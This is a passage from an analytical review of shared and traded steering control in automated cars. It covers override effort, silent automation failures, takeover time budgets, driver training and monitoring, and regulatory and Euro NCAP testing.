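If drivers are waiting on purpose, an easier override could encourage them to wait longer. In the earlier example, with a 20% chance of an error and a penalty of one unit for steering at once, a driver waits whenever the penalty for a late correction is below five units, since 0.2 × 5 = 1. If better steering reduces that penalty from six units to four, she waits half a second instead of steering at once, and loses some of the safety that the better steering provided.

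Under the large-corrections explanation, a less safe design can get higher ratings of control. If the hazard described earlier is three seconds away, and the correction begins after 0.5 seconds with a light override and 1.5 seconds with a heavy one, the sideways acceleration needed rises from 0.48 to 1.33 m/s². If ratings of control rose by half a point for each extra 1 m/s², drivers of the heavy car would report about 0.4 points more control despite having one second less to avoid a crash. A carmaker that tuned the steering to raise these ratings would therefore choose the heavy override, even though it is less safe.

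The Delft data give only weak reasons to expect that a lighter override would lower rated control. Peak torque had no detectable relation with rated control, and drivers gave higher ratings in the mode where they pushed less hard. Both results make sense if drivers were mostly judging whether they could overrule the car. A lighter override would lower their ratings if they were judging what they had just done. A carmaker could test which judgement matters by giving the same drivers two override thresholds and asking about each judgement separately. Until then, a small fall in rated control after an override is made lighter is not a good reason to make it heavier again.

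### When the automation comes back

The one-second delay before the Delft automation began to regain authority was very short for passing a motorcycle. If the car and motorcycle have a combined length of 6.5 metres and the car gains on the motorcycle by 2.8 metres a second, they are side by side for about 2.3 seconds. A driver who relaxes as he draws level will feel the motor start to pull him back with more than half the pass still to go.

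One participant complained that the car returned to its lane too early and risked a crash, but it is unclear from the comment whether the automation had just regained authority. George and colleagues recommend "intuitive re-engagement mechanisms", but they tested only one delay, so there is no way to tell from their experiment whether another would work better.

Automation that waits for a clear path before resuming may still resume too early, because a car that has failed to detect a motorcyclist will also register the path beside him as clear. After a silent failure, only the driver knows that something was wrong. That favours leaving the automation off until the driver deliberately turns it on again, for instance with a button. However, the driver may then forget that she is steering alone. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop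 and colleagues) cites on-road research in which drivers were confused about the car's mode after a Level 3 system handed back control. A design with a button would therefore need a clear signal that the car is no longer steering.

This choice depends little on which explanation is right, because complacent drivers, trusting drivers and drivers who waited on purpose all need time to finish a correction once they start it.

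### Keeping the driver's hands in the steering

Supporters of shared control want the driver to steer all the time, and the faster reactions at Delft give them some support. The participants' comments support them less than they might seem to, because people valued being able to take the wheel at any time, which a traded system also allows if it yields at once. Shared control is supposed to have the further benefit that a driver in continuous contact with the wheel feels an error begin.

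Contact with the wheel should help most when the automation turns it the wrong way. A designer could therefore use gentle shared steering on roads where the car often moves sideways near other people, as it did in the Delft simulator, and expect less benefit on a straight motorway.

Regulation is moving towards requiring less hand contact with the wheel on faster roads. In April 2026 a proposed amendment to UN Regulation No. 171 would have allowed cars to omit requests to hold the wheel on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. At that speed, a driver who needs half a second to bring her hands back to the wheel travels 18 metres in that time, so the system has to leave her at least that much more room.

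### What the car can tell the driver

A takeover request is useful only if the driver notices it. A driver reading a magazine may miss an icon but is unlikely to miss a loud tone. In NHTSA's experiments with Level 3 systems, the most effective requests included a non-visual signal. Bazilinskyy and colleagues report that drivers in the review of 129 takeover experiments also responded faster when sound or vibration accompanied a visual signal.

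A driver can take over quickly but still do it badly. *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (UK Department for Transport, 2025) studied 97 people who read, ate, played a game or did other things while riding in simulated self-driving cars. The car requested a takeover at roadworks or when a traffic jam cleared. People using phones often took over quickly but kept using them after they had started driving. Participants rarely checked their mirrors. The report suggests that the display should explain the reason for the request, so that drivers know what to look for.

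The eight professional driving assessors in the study by Bazilinskyy and colleagues also wanted to understand why the car was handing over. They sat in the back of a car behind a dummy steering wheel, watching the road on a screen, while a hidden driver simulated the automation. They generally kept watching the traffic even though the system they were testing allowed them to look away. But they assess driving professionally and the trips were short, so their vigilance is a poor guide to what commuters would do.

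In a silent failure, the car makes no takeover request that it could explain, but it can still show what it is about to do and which road users it has detected. A driver who sees an arrow pointing left and no symbol for the motorcyclist on her left may notice the error before the car moves. The Delft team's advice to communicate intent is most promising here, because an intent signal doesn't require the car to detect its own error.

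The expectation explanation is a strong reason to add such a display, since it could correct the driver's belief that the car has seen the obstacle. It would help a complacent driver less, because he may not look at it. A sound announcing every manoeuvre would get his attention at first, but with hundreds of correct announcements for each wrong one, he would soon have good reason to stop listening. Drivers would also have to look away from the road to compare the display with it. The Delft car had no display, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit would outweigh these drawbacks.

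### Time budgets and why silent failures have none

For cars that do recognise their limits, researchers have studied in detail how much notice a driver needs. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, review 100 articles on the subject. They measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, typically a turn of the wheel by more than two degrees or a press of the brake pedal by more than 10%. They then divide the time budget into two parts:

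time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time left to steer or brake, and to allow for drivers who are slower than predicted. In the experiments the review uses to calculate it, takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer in the recommended budgets averaged 6.00 seconds. Together they suggest a budget of roughly nine seconds. Researchers have most often used seven seconds, although some found that it left drivers poorly aware of the traffic.

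The six-second buffer is less well supported than it seems. It is an average based on the recommendations of ten studies, and one study that recommended 15 seconds contributed a buffer of almost 12. Without that study, the average falls to 5.3 seconds. Most of the studies also recommended the longest budget they tested, or tested only one, so the average partly reflects which budgets researchers chose to test. A study that compares four and seven seconds, for example, can't show whether nine would be better still.

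A 2024 experiment by Wu and colleagues, listed in the review, shows why a slow takeover can be harmless. The cars travelled at 60 km/h, and the last column is the time budget minus the average takeover time.

| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

Drivers took 1.4 seconds longer to react when they had 11 seconds to take over than when they had three, but they still had over six seconds more to complete the manoeuvre. A carmaker that chose between these time budgets by reaction time alone would therefore pick the three-second one, which is the most dangerous.

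Average takeover times also don't show that a few drivers take far longer than the rest. In the British simulators, some participants took more than the ten seconds allowed by the rules for automated lane keeping. Nobody had told them about that limit, so they may have been taking their time, but even putting the lid back on a pen could delay a driver. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a suitable buffer.

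One hypothesis is that outcomes improve as the time budget for a takeover grows, then slowly decline once it becomes unnecessarily long, since drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. These outcomes combine safety, comfort and efficiency, which can favour different budgets. One study that tested budgets of up to 60 seconds recommended 10 seconds as a balance between safety and efficiency, while another recommended 45 seconds over 15 because older people preferred it.

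None of this helps in a silent failure. When the car issues a request, the designer chooses the budget *B*, and a driver who takes over after *t* seconds has *B* − *t* left. When the car fails silently, the driver has

*F* − (*n* + *d* + *m*)

where *F* is the time from the start of the error to the collision, and *n*, *d* and *m* are the times she needs to notice, decide and move. If a collision is three seconds away and she needs 1 second to notice, 0.8 to decide and 0.3 to move, she has 0.9 seconds left. Raising *B* from seven seconds to ten changes nothing, because the car never starts the countdown.

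*Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, 2026) therefore limits time budgets to situations that the car can foresee, such as the end of a motorway. For sudden hazards, Liang argues, the car needs an automated fallback. But a fallback triggered by the same sensors that missed the motorcyclist will miss him too, so it needs an independent way of detecting him.

Designers can sometimes lengthen *F* instead, by limiting how sharply the automation may steer. At a constant sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², a faulty manoeuvre moves the car 1.5 metres in 1 second. The same movement takes 1.7 seconds at 1 m/s² and 2.4 seconds at 0.5 m/s². Drivers will take longer to notice a gentler error, but this probably won't use up all the extra time, since drivers in Mole's study reacted later to gentle failures and still had more time left when they took over. But a steering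 limit doesn't help when the car fails by going straight ahead, and it could prevent the automation from swerving around a real obstacle.

The danger also has to be visible. Safe-D (2021), a project at a US university research centre, modelled drivers' braking and steering using data from real crashes and near-crashes and from its own simulator experiment on silent failures. It found that visual cues are important. This agrees with the expectation explanation and suggests that designers should avoid errors that are hard to notice until the last second, for example by keeping the car further from other road users.

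### What practice and warnings can teach

Telling drivers about a system's limits is easy, but the evidence suggests that it does little by itself to prevent crashes. In the third Swedish track experiment, 27% of drivers crashed despite learning that the system did not detect objects on the road, compared with 31% in the second, where drivers were not taught this. The second experiment had only 16 drivers, so the comparison cannot rule out a useful effect.

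Practice has worked better than just telling drivers that the car can fail. Drivers in Payre's study responded sooner after a fuller training course, and the 16 trainees in DeGuzman's took over sooner when they could recognise the kind of failure that was coming. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite on-road studies in which people took over faster as they gained experience over several rides. Drivers in all these studies seem to have benefited from rehearsing the takeover or the situation that calls for it.

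Everyday use can make drivers comfortable with a car without teaching them where it fails. In another project, Safe-D found that time with an automated system changed people's behaviour and attitudes but not their knowledge of the system. Comfort does not always lead to inattention, though. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Simulator Study Found That Drivers Directed More Attention to the Road Ahead* (2022) describes drivers who looked at the road more as they gained experience over four sessions. They were using a form of adaptive cruise control and may have had to steer for themselves, which would have given them a reason to keep looking.

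Each explanation for delayed reactions suggests different training. Complacent drivers need occasional failures after long periods without any, so that they practise noticing failures as well as steering. Drivers who expect too much of the car need to encounter objects it fails to detect. Drivers who wait on purpose need to see how quickly the required correction grows. If small corrections feel insignificant to a driver, the instructor should replay the drive and show her the collision that her early correction prevented. She might then come to associate feeling in control with acting early.

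George and colleagues recommend familiarisation sessions and reminders that the driver remains responsible. All their participants received both, so the experiment had no untrained group for comparison. The reminders may have made participants feel responsible, since ratings of responsibility were high in both modes. But a reminder can make drivers feel more responsible for a crash without making them better able to prevent it. The team points out that participants accepted responsibility even where the system's limitations may have left them unable to fulfil it.

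Instructions also need to be specific. The British participants were told only to take over "as soon as you feel ready and safe to do so", and the researchers think this vagueness helped produce such different takeovers. A better instruction would be to put the phone down, check the mirrors and find the reason for the request before steering. Training also has to attract owners, since most never have to take a course. *Training Drivers on L2 Automated Systems* (2026), from the National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence, addresses this problem in a pilot study.

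### What cameras and steering sensors can catch

Monitoring the driver is the most direct answer to complacency, if the car measures attention and not just whether a hand is on the wheel. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) compared seven manufacturers' Level 2 systems from around 2017 and found that they mostly relied on steering or lane position instead of measuring attention. Only General Motors used a camera facing the driver.

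The warnings also came slowly. In Tesla's system of the time, the first beeps came about 15 seconds after the first visual warning, and the car began to slow after about 30 seconds. At 110 km/h, it would have travelled roughly 460 metres before the beeps and over 900 metres before it began to slow. Warnings this slow can help when a driver has fallen asleep or stopped supervising altogether, but not when a driver looks away for four seconds just as the automation makes a mistake.

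Cameras can respond sooner, but they can't detect every kind of delay. They would catch a driver looking at his phone but miss one who is looking at the motorcyclist and assumes the car has detected the motorcyclist too. They also shouldn't penalise a driver who has seen the danger and is getting ready to steer. If the expectation explanation is right, a car could keep all drivers' eyes on the road and many could still react late, as happened on the Swedish track.

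*Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, a British evidence review of Level 2 driving, recommends monitoring based on physiological data, which might reveal more about a driver's state of mind. Liang and colleagues are more cautious about using these signals to predict takeover time, because noise and movement disturb the signals. Their review finds much better support for steering and pedal sensors. It is inconsistent about cameras, describing measures of visual attention as ready for use in the text but as "emerging" in a table.

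A car should also keep monitoring the driver after he has taken over. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite a study of automated driving in which drivers needed at least 15 seconds before they watched the road ahead as much as in normal manual driving. A system that treats a takeover as complete when the driver moves the wheel could require a second decision from him while he is still recovering from the first.

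### What regulators and consumer tests examine

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which came into force on 22 September 2024, covers driver engagement. According to GlobalAutoRegs, proposed amendments would change the requirements for detecting that drivers have disengaged, judging whether they are looking at the road, and responding when they are unavailable. In May 2026 the UK proposed further changes to the timing of that detection and to steering support at the system's limits, but GlobalAutoRegs lists a later document that supersedes the UK proposal. The summaries of these proposals don't mention override effort or tests of how ordinary drivers respond to a silent failure.

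Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, goes beyond the legal minimum. Its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) applies from January 2026, and the organisation has announced that it will emphasise driver monitoring more. Its separate protocol for grading assistance systems, *Assisted Driving*, has sections on driver monitoring, "driving collaboration" and system failure.

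Driving collaboration tests are the natural place to measure how much effort an override takes, since an engineer can do this with a torque sensor and a test driver, and the result won't depend on whether the driver likes the experience. A system failure test can show whether a car detects its own faults and how it responds. Neither test shows how many ordinary people would notice a mistake that the car has missed, and the protocol's table of contents lists no section on this.

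Such a test would be expensive because it needs a new driver for every unexpected failure. If 24 drivers all avoid the hazard, the true crash rate could still be as high as 12% at the 95% confidence level. Sixty successful drivers would lower that limit to about 5%. Regulators could reserve these trials for new kinds of steering control and rely on engineering measurements for small changes to an approved system.

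### Why ratings of control can't replace behavioural tests

Asking drivers how much control they felt takes far fewer resources, and George and colleagues suggest that evaluations like theirs could contribute to the safety case a carmaker presents for approval. Their method combines ratings with measured behaviour. Both are needed because, in their results, ratings of control rose when drivers reacted later and had no clear relation to how close drivers came to a collision. They also warn that people may report feeling in control when they have limited ability to change the outcome.

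Carmakers could also raise the ratings without making the car safer. The Delft automation followed a fixed path and never adapted to the participants, yet some of them felt that it understood them. George and colleagues conclude that careful tuning of the steering may produce this feeling without real understanding. Drivers may also feel more in control than they are. Joystick users in an earlier experiment still felt in control while the computer removed 90% of their error.

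Liang and colleagues point out that people's reports about a takeover are limited by faulty memory and by how well people can assess themselves, and they recommend combining these reports with other measures. But averaging the scores can favor a less safe car. If one car scores 6 out of 10 for safety and 9 for drivers' experience, and another scores 8 and 6, the first has the higher average, 7.5 to 7. Regulators should instead require every design to pass the safety test, and let carmakers use drivers' ratings to choose between those that pass.

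Drivers' ratings of how much control they felt can't serve as a safety measure by themselves, whichever explanation of the Delft result is right. If feeling in control makes drivers complacent, a high rating may be a warning sign. If large corrections create the feeling, a high rating may follow a narrow escape. If gentle failures cause both delayed reactions and the feeling of control, the rating depends on which failure the tester chose.

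Ratings are more informative when compared with behaviour. Before a test, drivers could estimate their chance of catching an error that the car doesn't announce. If their average estimate is 95% but only 72% of them avoid the hazard, they have overestimated themselves by 23 percentage points. Two cars with the same crash rate could differ greatly on this measure, and drivers are more likely to be tempted to look away in the car where they overestimate themselves more.
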